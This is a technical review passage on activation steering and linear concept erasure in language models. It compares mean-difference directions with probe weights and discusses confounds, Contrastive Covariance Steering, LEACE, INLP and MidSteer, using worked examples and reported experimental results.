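Gemma's results are much higher than predicted for both concepts. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to the mean difference, which in Gemma contains a large component that neither separates the classes nor steers. To see why this makes the prediction too low, suppose that δ = (3, 4) and that the second coordinate affects neither the concept nor unrelated text. The direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with δ. A push of length 3 along (1, 0) moves the first coordinate as far as a push of length 5 along δ. Since only that coordinate disturbs unrelated text,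 (1, 0) reaches the budget with a push 0.6 times as long. The formula therefore predicts that (1, 0) will have 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of δ's effect, but the effects are the same because both pushes move the first coordinate equally.

In that example, (1, 0) would look 1.67 times as good as δ at equal length and equally good at equal side effect. For sentiment in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ tied with δ at equal side effect. If its push was 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as δ's, the cosine was what the prediction implies, and effects grow in proportion to the push, the same direction would have had about 0.7 times the effect of δ at equal length. At one class gap it would have had about 0.3 times the effect, so Marks and Tegmark's rule would have turned the tie into a roughly threefold advantage for δ.

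### Concepts that are easy to read and hard to steer

Sometimes the choice between w and δ hardly matters because neither has much effect. In the upper layers of LLaMA, Sadeghi and Becker could still detect truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.94. But the steering effect of δ fell from 0.46 at layer 10 to 0.01 at layer 28, even though the side-effect budget was larger there. The information is still in the activation, but the model has presumably finished using it at that position.

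Correct reasoning may be harder to steer toward. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) could predict whether a model's reasoning would succeed by using probes on early activations, but steering along directions from such probes did not improve the answers. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically in a 3-million-parameter model they trained to solve number puzzles by trying operations and backing out of dead ends. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that reached about 0.94 by the end of the solution.

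Nwadike and colleagues then steered with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. They scaled all of these to the same length before varying the strength. None of the three consistently improved the model's reasoning. Since the optimised vectors failed too, a better choice between w and δ would probably not have helped. One likely reason is that the right next step differs from puzzle to puzzle, so there may be no single displacement that corrects wrong solutions, even if every correct solution changes the activations in a similar way.

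## When is the mean difference the wrong direction?

The mean difference δ steers badly when the examples with and without the concept differ in something else, such as topic. It can also fail when the labels describe the text but the researcher wants to change the model's response to it. Collecting more examples of the same kind makes δ more precise but corrects neither problem.

### Noise and confounds

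Unwanted variation is noise if it is independent of the label and a confound if it is correlated with it. Variation in topic can be either, depending on the dataset. Suppose positive sentiment moves a model's activations by (2, 0), and changing a review's topic from films to food moves them by (2, 2). Each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 1. In one dataset, half of the reviews in each class are about food. In another, 90 per cent of the positive reviews and 10 per cent of the negative ones are about food.

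| | Balanced topics | Skewed topics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference δ | (2, 0) | (3.6, 1.6) |
| Within-class covariance Σ_W | [2, 1; 1, 2] | [1.36, 0.36; 0.36, 1.36] |
| Direction of the LDA weights | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0.2) |

In the balanced data, the topic is noise. It raises both coordinates, so the probe puts a negative weight on x₂ to cancel it, as with any suppressor. But the topic adds the same amount to both class averages, so δ stays at (2, 0).

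In the skewed data, the topic is a confound. Food is 80 percentage points more common among the positive reviews, so

δ = (2, 0) + 0.8 × (2, 2) = (3.6, 1.6)

Adding this vector to the activation for a negative film review makes it fully positive, but also takes it four-fifths of the way to being about food.

Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance returns the same contaminated vector, because the pattern of a two-valued label is δ. No other formula based on these averages and covariances can do better. If sentiment really moved activations by (3.6, 1.6) and the topic had no effect, ordinary noise could produce the same averages and covariances. The right steering vector would then be different, but any such formula would give the same answer. Inverting the covariance weakens the topic's contribution here, because the topic still varies within each class, but it would weaken a genuine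 part of the concept just as much.

Topic labels would solve the problem, because the positive and negative averages differ by (2, 0) within both the food reviews and the film reviews. They wouldn't help if every positive review were about food and every negative one about films, because neither topic would have both positive and negative reviews to compare.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use other concepts as a substitute for topic labels. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), assumes that a nuisance such as topic varies among texts about many concepts, while the target concept varies mainly among its own texts. It has four steps:

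1. Average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a common centre. The target's displacement, δ_t, is its average minus this centre.
2. For each concept c, compute the scatter S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, where Σ_c is the covariance within that concept's texts. Along any direction, the scatter gives the mean squared distance of the texts from the common centre.
3. Subtract r times the average scatter of the other concepts from the target's scatter: A_t = S_t − r S̄, where S̄ is that average.
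4. Find the k directions along which A_t is largest (its leading eigenvectors) and keep only the part of δ_t that lies in the space they span.

A two-coordinate example shows why this can remove a topic. Let the target concept move activations by (2, 0) and the topic by (0, 10), with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The topic occurs in 90 per cent of the target's texts and in half of the texts for each of many other concepts. The displacement is then δ_t = (2, 4), which is 63 degrees from the concept's true direction, and

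A_t = [5, 8; 8, 26] − r [1, 0; 0, 26]

The target and the other concepts have the same scatter along the topic axis, 26, because every text lies 5 units from the centre on that axis, apart from noise, whether or not it has the topic. The skew therefore appears only in the off-diagonal entry, 8, which is nonzero because the concept and the topic occur together. If we keep one direction, it is 38 degrees from the concept with r = 1, 8 degrees with r = 3 and 2 degrees with r = 10, so the method can depend heavily on r.

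Inverting the covariance rescales every component of δ and produces a filter, whereas CCS either keeps the component along each eigenvector unchanged or removes it, so what remains is a part of δ on its original scale. Xenos and colleagues keep at most 32 directions, so in a model with thousands of coordinates CCS discards almost all of them. One weakness is that the eigenvectors depend on the choice of coordinates, so rescaling the activations can change which parts of δ CCS keeps.

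To test the method, Xenos and colleagues added a confound to the data for ten AxBench concepts. They sorted the texts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed set, the unprojected displacement had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306. The CCS vector had a cosine of 0.07 with the topic direction, and its score fell by 12 per cent, to 0.543. Using topic labels to delete the topic direction gave a score of 0.583, so CCS recovered most of the loss without those labels.

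They then compared CCS with six other steering methods on three language models and four benchmarks. CCS had the highest score of any steering method in all 12 combinations. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Benchmark | No steering | Prompting | Mean difference | Best other steering method | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
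| Personality traits (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 89.4 |

Across the three models, CCS scored 75 to 151 per cent higher than the mean difference on AxBench, though asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. Some margins were tiny, such as on personality traits in Llama, where CCS scored 83.1 and the next-best method 82.9. In a blind study, 23 raters ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the language-model judge, with CCS first.

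Part of the lead comes from tuning, because Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, CCS still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. Projection alone raised the ordinary mean difference's AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36. Dropping thousands of directions also removes sampling error from δ, so this gain doesn't necessarily mean that natural AxBench data contain large confounds. The result with the planted topic is better evidence that CCS removes a confound.

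The other concepts also have to be well chosen. Xenos and colleagues tested the method on 20 concepts. The score improved markedly with 5 to 10 other concepts, peaked at 20 and declined at 50. One possible reason for the decline is that a larger pool is more likely to include concepts related to the target, so the method subtracts part of what it should keep.

### A perfect detector that pushes the wrong way

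A mean difference can fail even when it separates the classes perfectly. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small model, 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. They wanted the model to refuse the questions about invented entities, but it made up answers to about 70 per cent of them.

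The mean difference between the two sets of activations, invented minus real, had an AUROC of 1.000. But adding it to the model's activations reduced refusals and led to more made-up answers. Galeone and colleagues don't report the size of this effect.

The labels help to explain the failure because they record whether an entity exists, not whether the model refuses. Moving an activation along δ brings it closer to the average for invented entities, where this model usually makes something up. Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the model's output layer, and the average activation for invented entities scored lower along it than the average for real ones. If refusal depends on that score, the readout doesn't meet the condition β·δ > 0 in Belrose's theorem, so the theorem gives no guarantee for δ.

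To build the refusal direction, they averaged the vocabulary vectors of "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built a second detector in the same way, from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". The cosines were all low:

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Mean difference and refusal | −0.06 |
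| Word-based detector and refusal | 0.12 |
| Mean difference and word-based detector | 0.11 |

Galeone and colleagues found that a low cosine between detection and control does not mean a behaviour will be hard to steer. A direction built from two vocabulary vectors easily stopped the model from wrapping its output in code formatting, even though the mean difference for formatting was nearly at right angles to that direction. Llama-3.2-1B had a similarly low cosine of 0.20 between the word-based detector and refusal, yet it refused all the questions about invented entities without any steering.

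Hand-picked directions also have problems. The two word lists overlap, with "I" on the positive side of both, "The" on the negative side of both, and "It" on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were at right angles and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11 between the two directions. Galeone and colleagues found values of 0.12 to 0.20 across four models, which may therefore largely reflect which words they chose.

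It's also unclear whether their refusal direction is the one that controls refusal. In a trial with 20 invented entities, the word-based detector raised refusals from 60 to 85 per cent, while the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector raised them to 80 per cent. A mixture of the two, rotated 15 degrees from the detector, later raised refusals from 13 to 60 per cent on harder questions. They did not test the unrotated detector on those questions, so the effect of the rotation is unknown.

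Most mean differences probably don't fail the way this one does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that, across 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality, steering worked better where the two classes were more standard deviations apart along δ. When the labels describe the behaviour itself, separation is therefore a useful sign that steering will work.

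### A direction shared with other kinds of error

Even labels that describe the behaviour can give a direction that is not specific to it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. Liu called these errors overthinking and compared them with two other kinds, wrong facts and broken logic. For each kind, Liu computed the steering vector by subtracting the average activation for the errors from the average for correct answers to the same questions.

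The three vectors were very similar. Liu averaged them to get a shared direction and found that 88 per cent of the overthinking vector's squared length lay along it. So the overthinking vector mostly captured the difference between right and wrong answers and contained little specific to overthinking.

Liu tried to correct the errors with 29 steering configurations, including mean differences, probe weights and several directions at once, on a test set of 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy, and steering along the shared direction lowered it by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions changed it by 0.3 points on average.

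Liu favors the explanation that the error signal shares directions with the computation that solves the question, but also accepts that correct reasoning may need the overthinking direction itself, so that changing it does harm. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. A small non-linear network trained on the same examples did raise accuracy by 2.8 points, which suggests that using a single fixed vector was part of the problem.

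The 88 per cent figure should be read with care because the shared direction is an average that includes the overthinking vector. Even three orthogonal vectors of equal length would each have a third of their squared length along their average. Liu contrasts overthinking with refusal, which steering could change and whose direction was 99.9 per cent specific. But the average did not include the refusal vector, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

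### What can patterns and weights reveal about causes?

Brain-imaging researchers had already asked when a pattern or a weight supports a causal claim. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, argue that this depends on the order of events. The researcher may choose a stimulus at random and then measure the brain (a stimulus-based experiment), or measure the brain and then record what the person does (a response-based experiment).

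A channel is relevant for encoding if, considered alone, it varies with the condition. It is relevant for decoding if it still helps to predict the condition when all the other channels are known. In a linear Gaussian setting, the first means that the channel has a non-zero entry in the pattern, and the second that it has a non-zero weight in the best decoder.

| Pattern entry | Weight | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
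|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero | Not considered | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
| Zero | Not considered | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not considered | Zero or non-zero | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Non-zero | Zero | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
| Zero | Non-zero | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |

A pattern alone identifies effects only in stimulus-based experiments. In response-based experiments, a channel can vary with the response because a hidden process drives both. Weights alone are inconclusive in either case. For example, if a stimulus affects channel 1, which affects channel 2, then channel 2 has zero weight even though the stimulus affects it. Weights become informative when combined with patterns. Weichwald and colleagues combined them in EEG from 18 men who either rested or planned a reaching movement,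 and inferred that some higher brain areas responded to the instruction only through other brain activity.

Steering combines the two kinds of experiment. The text comes before the activation, and the activation comes before the model's answer. A mean difference between two kinds of text can identify effects of the text if the researcher varied the concept independently of everything else, but steering requires a cause of the answer. Galeone and colleagues' mean difference reflected the type of question, and these rules don't imply that it would also cause refusals.

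The rules also assume faithfulness, which means that causal effects never cancel exactly. Noise cancellation can violate this assumption. In the heartbeat example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. If a later layer computes x₁ − x₂, its output is s, which is uncorrelated with x₂. According to the table, x₂ would not be a cause of the output, but raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. So later layers may still use a coordinate whose entry in the pattern is zero.

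### Which remedies have evidence?

With **matched pairs**, each example with the concept has a partner that differs only in the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs per concept, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The average difference within pairs still equals the difference between the class averages, but the chef now cancels out because it appears in both classes. Anything that always accompanies the concept remains, including the word "happy" itself.

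The logic is sound, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) recommends such contrasts to reduce confounding from content. There is less direct evidence that they steer better. The method in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each positive activation with its nearest negative one, and its vectors beat the plain mean difference on average at every strength. But it also filters the vectors and splits them into several components, so the gain may not come from the pairing. Liu's correct and incorrect answers came from the same questions, and steering still did not work.

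Xenos and colleagues tested **balanced data** directly by deliberately skewing the topic mix. The same method scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed one. However, a researcher can balance only attributes that someone has thought of and measured. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same limit for statistical methods that adjust for confounders after data collection.

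Intervention tests can catch confounds that nobody anticipated. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to judge whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model almost always answered "entailment", so it was right on nearly every entailment and wrong on every contradiction. Because its successes and failures also differed in the correct label, a mean difference between them was likely to pick up that label.

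Yuan and Vlachos's steering vector made the model favour the answer "contradiction" without improving its reasoning. When they applied it only to contradictions, accuracy rose from 0 to 100 per cent. When they applied it to 500 entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because the model now called 298 of them contradictions. Steering only the final label token reproduced the full effect on contradictions, while steering only the reasoning before it had no effect.

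A weaker intervention might have done less damage. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength corrected the answers on contradictions without harming those on entailments, but their figures show perfect accuracy on the original task at several lower strengths. They suggest balancing the successes and failures by label, but did not test this.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) applies a similar check when choosing test prompts. Steering must change the intended behaviour, and by at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour in the study. A vector that passes such a test is useful, but what it represents remains uncertain. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors pointing in clearly different directions produced the same behaviour in two models and across five traits.

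## How does linear concept erasure use both directions?

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the standard linear method, uses the filter w to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference δ. Projecting out δ alone also erases the concept but changes the activations more than necessary, while projecting out w alone usually leaves most of the concept in place.

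### When does every linear decoder fail?

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that all classes have the same average activation if and only if no linear decoder can reach a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as the one that logistic regression minimises. For a concept with two values, equal averages mean δ = 0.

To prove the first half, suppose the class averages are equal. As in Belrose's steering theorem, replacing each example's score with the average score of its class can't raise the average loss. A linear decoder's average score for a class is its score for the class's average activation, so after the replacement every example gets the same score. The original decoder's average loss was therefore at least as high as that of a constant guess.

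For the other half, suppose δ is not zero. The best constant guess for logistic regression gives every example the probability π, the share of positive examples. If we now give the decoder the small weights εδ, its average loss changes by about

−ε π(1 − π)|δ|²

which is negative, so this decoder beats the constant guess.

The guarantee covers a probe's loss but not every measure of its performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't force the AUROC, a measure of ranking, to 0.5. Suppose nine out of ten positive examples have the value 1 and the tenth has −9, while nine out of ten negative examples have −1 and the tenth has 9. Both averages are 0, yet a cut-off at 0 classifies 90 per cent of the examples correctly and the AUROC is 0.81. Real activations are rarely this lopsided, but an AUROC slightly above 0.5 after erasure doesn't mean the eraser has a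 bug.

### Projecting out the probe's weights

The obvious way to erase a concept is to train a probe and delete the direction it uses:

x′ = x − w (w·x)/(w·w)

The old probe then gives every activation a score of 0. But the gap between the class averages becomes δ − w (w·δ)/(w·w), which is zero only if w and δ are parallel. In the two-channel Gaussian example, with w = (1, 2) and δ = (3, 0), the gap becomes

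(3, 0) − (0.6, 1.2) = (2.4, −1.2)

After the edit, a new decoder that computes 2x₁ − x₂ is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the best decoder before the edit. In general, the length of the remaining gap is the original length times the sine of the angle between w and δ. At a cosine of 0.3, which is typical of Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes in LLaMA, 95 per cent of the length remains.

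To deal with this, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, projects out its weights, and repeats this on what is left until no new classifier beats guessing. In the two-channel example, the second round would remove 2x₁ − x₂, the only dimension left, although erasing the concept required removing only one of the two dimensions.

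Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors. They used the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men, the 7,500 most strongly associated with women and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds of INLP. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. That high number is probably due more to INLP than to gender, because the averages of three classes can differ in at most two directions, and removing those two is enough to prevent any linear decoder from recovering gender from the same data.

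Two years later, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection along the mean difference blocked linear decoding about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also disturbed the rest of the space less, measured by how often a random word's nearest neighbours changed. INLP did better on WEAT, a standard test of biased associations between words.

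### Measuring with w and subtracting along δ

Consider any edit that measures with one vector, g, and subtracts along another, d:

x′ = x − d (g·(x − μ))

where μ is the average activation. The gap becomes δ − d (g·δ), which is zero only if d points along δ. If we set d = δ, the remaining condition is g·δ = 1. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use this calculation to contrast the two kinds of removal. Removing the filter deletes the coordinate that one particular detector reads, while removing the pattern deletes the information that all linear detectors use.

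The condition leaves a lot of freedom in g, and g determines how far the edit moves the activations. The mean squared change is |δ|² times the variance of g·x. When g·δ = 1, this equals

π(1 − π)|δ|² / R²

where R is the correlation between g·x and the label. The better g predicts the label, the smaller the edit. The best linear predictor is the discriminant w = Σ⁻¹δ, and scaling it so that g·δ = 1 gives LEACE for a two-valued concept:

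x′ = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ)/(wᵀδ)

The length of w cancels, so w can also be the LDA weights computed from the within-class covariance. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) erases the concept with a smaller mean squared change. The formula minimizes the change in each coordinate separately, so it remains optimal if some coordinates matter more than others.

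Belrose and colleagues write the general method, which also handles more than two classes, as three steps:

1. Whiten the activations by multiplying x − μ by Σ^(−1/2).
2. Project out the directions in which the whitened class averages differ.
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by Σ^(1/2), and add μ back.

With two classes, the second step removes a single direction, u = Σ^(−1/2)δ. In the original coordinates, the three steps together subtract

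Σ^(1/2)u · (uᵀΣ^(−1/2)(x − μ))/(uᵀu)

Because Σ^(1/2)u = δ, uᵀΣ^(−1/2) = wᵀ, and uᵀu = wᵀδ, this expression equals the formula above. The projection is orthogonal in whitened coordinates, where the filter and the pattern coincide, and oblique in the original coordinates.

In the two-channel example, μ = (0, 0) and wᵀδ = 3, so

x′ = (x₁, x₂) − (3, 0)(x₁ + 2x₂)/3 = (−2x₂, x₂)

LEACE leaves x₂ unchanged and replaces x₁ with −2x₂, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. Projecting out δ sets x₁ to zero instead.

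| Edit | Edited activation | Gap left | Best linear accuracy | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | (3, 0) | 99% | 0 |
| Project out w | (0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂, −0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂) | (2.4, −1.2) | 90% | 0.53 |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.42 |
| Project out δ | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.27 |
| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | (0, 0) | 50% | 2.67 |

LEACE preserves the usual relation between the channels, in which x₁ tends to fall when x₂ rises. It doesn't preserve more information than projecting out δ, since x₂ determines the result of both edits, so a decoder retrained on the edited activations wouldn't benefit from this relation. The later layers of a language model might, because they were trained on activations that have it and aren't retrained after the edit.

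In Haufe and colleagues' forward model, x = aŝ + ε, the pattern a for the score ŝ = wᵀx is δ/(wᵀδ), so LEACE subtracts exactly aŝ and keeps the residual ε.

A poor estimate of Σ makes w a worse detector and the edit larger than it needs to be, but the erasure is still complete because the scaling gives g·δ = 1. An error in δ, however, leaves part of the gap in place. It therefore makes sense to estimate Σ from a large unlabelled sample and focus the labelling effort on estimating δ.

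### Erasing with the true labels

LEACE has to guess the label from the activation. When the true label is available for every example, a smaller edit is possible. A later post by EleutherAI derives this variant, called Oracle LEACE:

x′ = x + (π − z)δ

where z is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. With equally common classes, it subtracts half of δ from each positive example and adds half of δ to each negative one. In the two-channel example this moves x₁ by 1.5 in every case, for a mean squared change of 2.25. The same figure follows from the formula with R = 1, since the label correlates perfectly with itself.

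The derivation in the post regresses the activation on the label and keeps the residual. Oracle LEACE doesn't have to predict the label, so it doesn't need w or the covariance matrix.

The weakness of Oracle LEACE is that its edit depends on the label and can leave a trace of it. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for 80 per cent of positive examples and 20 per cent of negative ones. Then δ = 0.6, and with equal classes the edit changes the positive values to −0.3 or 0.7 and the negative values to 0.3 or 1.3. Both classes now average 0.5, so a linear decoder fails, but the four values are all different, so a nonlinear decoder can identify every label. Before the edit, it would have been right only 80 per cent of the time. EleutherAI saw something like this in preliminary experiments, where networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than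 networks trained on the originals. The post therefore recommends Oracle LEACE only for models that won't be trained on the edited data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the label, because it computes the edited activation from the original one alone.

EleutherAI's *free form leace* covers the case in between, where the edit may be any function of the activation but can't use the label. In the two-channel example, the smallest such edit has a mean squared change between 2.25 and 2.67.

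### From erasure to steering

Shifting activations along δ according to their label is a form of steering. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives the smallest affine edit that makes two classes linearly indistinguishable while changing only one of them. The edit adds the usual steering vector, the difference between the class averages, to the class being changed.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, start from the other common operation, projecting out δ. They prove that it is the same as LEACE when the activations have an average of zero and the identity matrix as their covariance. They then give LEACE a strength β:

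x′ = x − β δ · wᵀ(x − μ)/(wᵀδ)

The edit erases the concept when β = 1 and reverses the sign of the concept's covariance with every coordinate when β = 2. The second version is called LEACE-Switch. In the two-channel example, it moves the average positive activation, (1.5, 0), to the average negative one, (−1.5, 0), and vice versa.

The exchange runs in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer avoids this by measuring only the source concept. If c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of the activation with the labels "horse" and "motorcycle", and w₁ = Σ⁻¹c₁ is the filter for horses, then the edit is

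x′ = x + (c₂ − c₁) · w₁ᵀ(x − μ)/(w₁ᵀc₁)

The activation moves along the difference between the two patterns, by a distance that depends on its score on the horse filter. An activation with an average score doesn't move. Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE.

Gaintseva and colleagues tried this on the image generator SDXL and scored how well each picture matched the word "motorcycle". On prompts for a horse, all three methods raised the score from 49 to about 69. On prompts for a motorcycle, the plain method and LEACE-Switch lowered it from 71 to 53, while MidSteer left it at 71.

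They also tried to switch a Llama-2 chat model from toxicity to helpfulness. These are the results at strength 5, the highest they tested:

| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain, measuring with δ | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

The last column shows how well the model still writes about things like sarcasm and mathematics. Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the filter's effect, since both methods subtract along δ and only LEACE-Switch measures with w. The difference in damage is large, but the filter may not explain all of it, because the plain method also doesn't subtract the average activation. At strength 3, the plain method did little damage but didn't noticeably reduce toxicity either. MidSteer reduced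 toxicity by about a quarter but didn't increase helpfulness, which was meant to replace it.

### What erasure does to behaviour

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on BERT, an early language model. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession from them. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, while the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

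They also introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer in turn and fits each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have changed. Scrubbing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from LLaMA models more than doubled the number of bits they needed to predict each byte of text. Erasing random directions made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the models use something in the part-of-speech directions. However, parts of speech are correlated with so much else in language that the whole increase can't be attributed to grammar.

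Researchers had previously run such tests, called amnesic probing, with INLP. They erased a property and took any loss of performance as a sign that the model had been using it. Because INLP removes so many directions, some of the loss could come from damage to other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the tests and found that LEACE and a projection along the mean difference both did better than INLP on the controls for such damage. The two gave very similar results, so LEACE's smaller edit made little difference in these tests.

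*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) checked whether erasing a concept harms only the tasks that need it. It applied LEACE to three concepts at each of BERT's 12 layers, and 8 of 11 checks came out as expected. For example, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59 to 45.7 per cent on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But averaged over the deeper layers, erasing negation slightly improved performance on that task, apparently because it removed misleading similarities between sentences.

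Erasure can also be useful for removing an unwanted concept. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove the source or language of a document from its embedding, a vector that summarises the text. The embeddings of German and French summaries of Swiss court rulings had formed two clusters, one per language, and LEACE merged them. The benefit was larger when the concept lay along a direction of high variance. Deleting the highest-variance direction instead, which requires no labels, helped less consistently and reduced performance on a general benchmark much more.

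Fel and colleagues tested which direction to target by training a classifier to ignore a picture's background. In their 2,066 training images of birds, land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds always on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. They estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Then they trained the classifier on the frozen features of DINOv2, a vision model, and penalised any sensitivity to that direction. They measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

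| Penalised direction | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | About 90% |
| Logistic-regression weights | About 80% |
| Unpenalised discriminant | 61 to 63% |

A classifier insensitive to w can still respond to a displacement along δ, so this order is expected. The result for the discriminant is probably too low, though, because Fel and colleagues estimated the discriminant from only 512 images with 384 coordinates each, which makes the estimated covariance unreliable. When they erased the background instead of penalising it, projection, LEACE and INLP all did about as well as the penalties, as long as DINOv2 stayed frozen.

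A drop in probe performance doesn't show that a model's behaviour has changed. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), LEACE and INLP both made a concept harder for newly trained linear probes to detect, but the experiment generated no text after the erasure. The paper also shows that an eraser has to remove a direction completely, because a retrained decoder can use larger weights to compensate if the direction is only shrunk.

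### What linear erasure leaves behind

Making the class averages equal stops linear decoders from recovering the concept, but nonlinear decoders may still recover it. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier could only guess the gender of words after 35 rounds of INLP, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85 per cent accuracy. This cannot happen in the two-channel example, because its classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, so their distributions are identical once their averages match.

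Later nonlinear layers of a network can make the hidden information linearly decodable again. Suppose x₁ and x₂ rise together in one class and move in opposite directions in the other, and both average zero in each class. No linear decoder can separate the classes, but |x₁ + x₂| is larger on average in the first class. A layer of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs and set negative ones to zero, can compute |x₁ + x₂| by adding the outputs for x₁ + x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂). A linear decoder can then read the class from the next layer.

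Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at block 9 of a DINOv2 model that was still training. A retrained linear probe at that layer could barely detect the background (AUROC 0.59), while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. LEACE had made the class averages equal, but the covariances still had different orientations.

A concept can also return within a single layer. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a continuous quantity after the model's first block. On new data, a retrained linear probe explained essentially none of the quantity's variance, down from a share of 0.903 before erasure. After the attention step of the second block, the share was back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. The measurements don't show whether the model recomputed the same representation or built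 a different one. Either way, erasing a concept at one layer may not keep it from the output, which is why every layer is scrubbed.

Even at the erased layer, the guarantee holds only for the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among nurses. This happens if the gap between women and men points one way for nurses and the opposite way for surgeons, and the two cancel. To prevent this, they trained each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* instead requires equal averages within every category of the task.

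Nonlinear erasers have no simple formula and remove more of the activation than linear ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection to make the classes' whole distributions match, not just their averages. In its tests, the concept became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure left less of the original activation for other uses. Used alone, the method also had trouble removing strong linear signals unless it discarded most of the dimensions.
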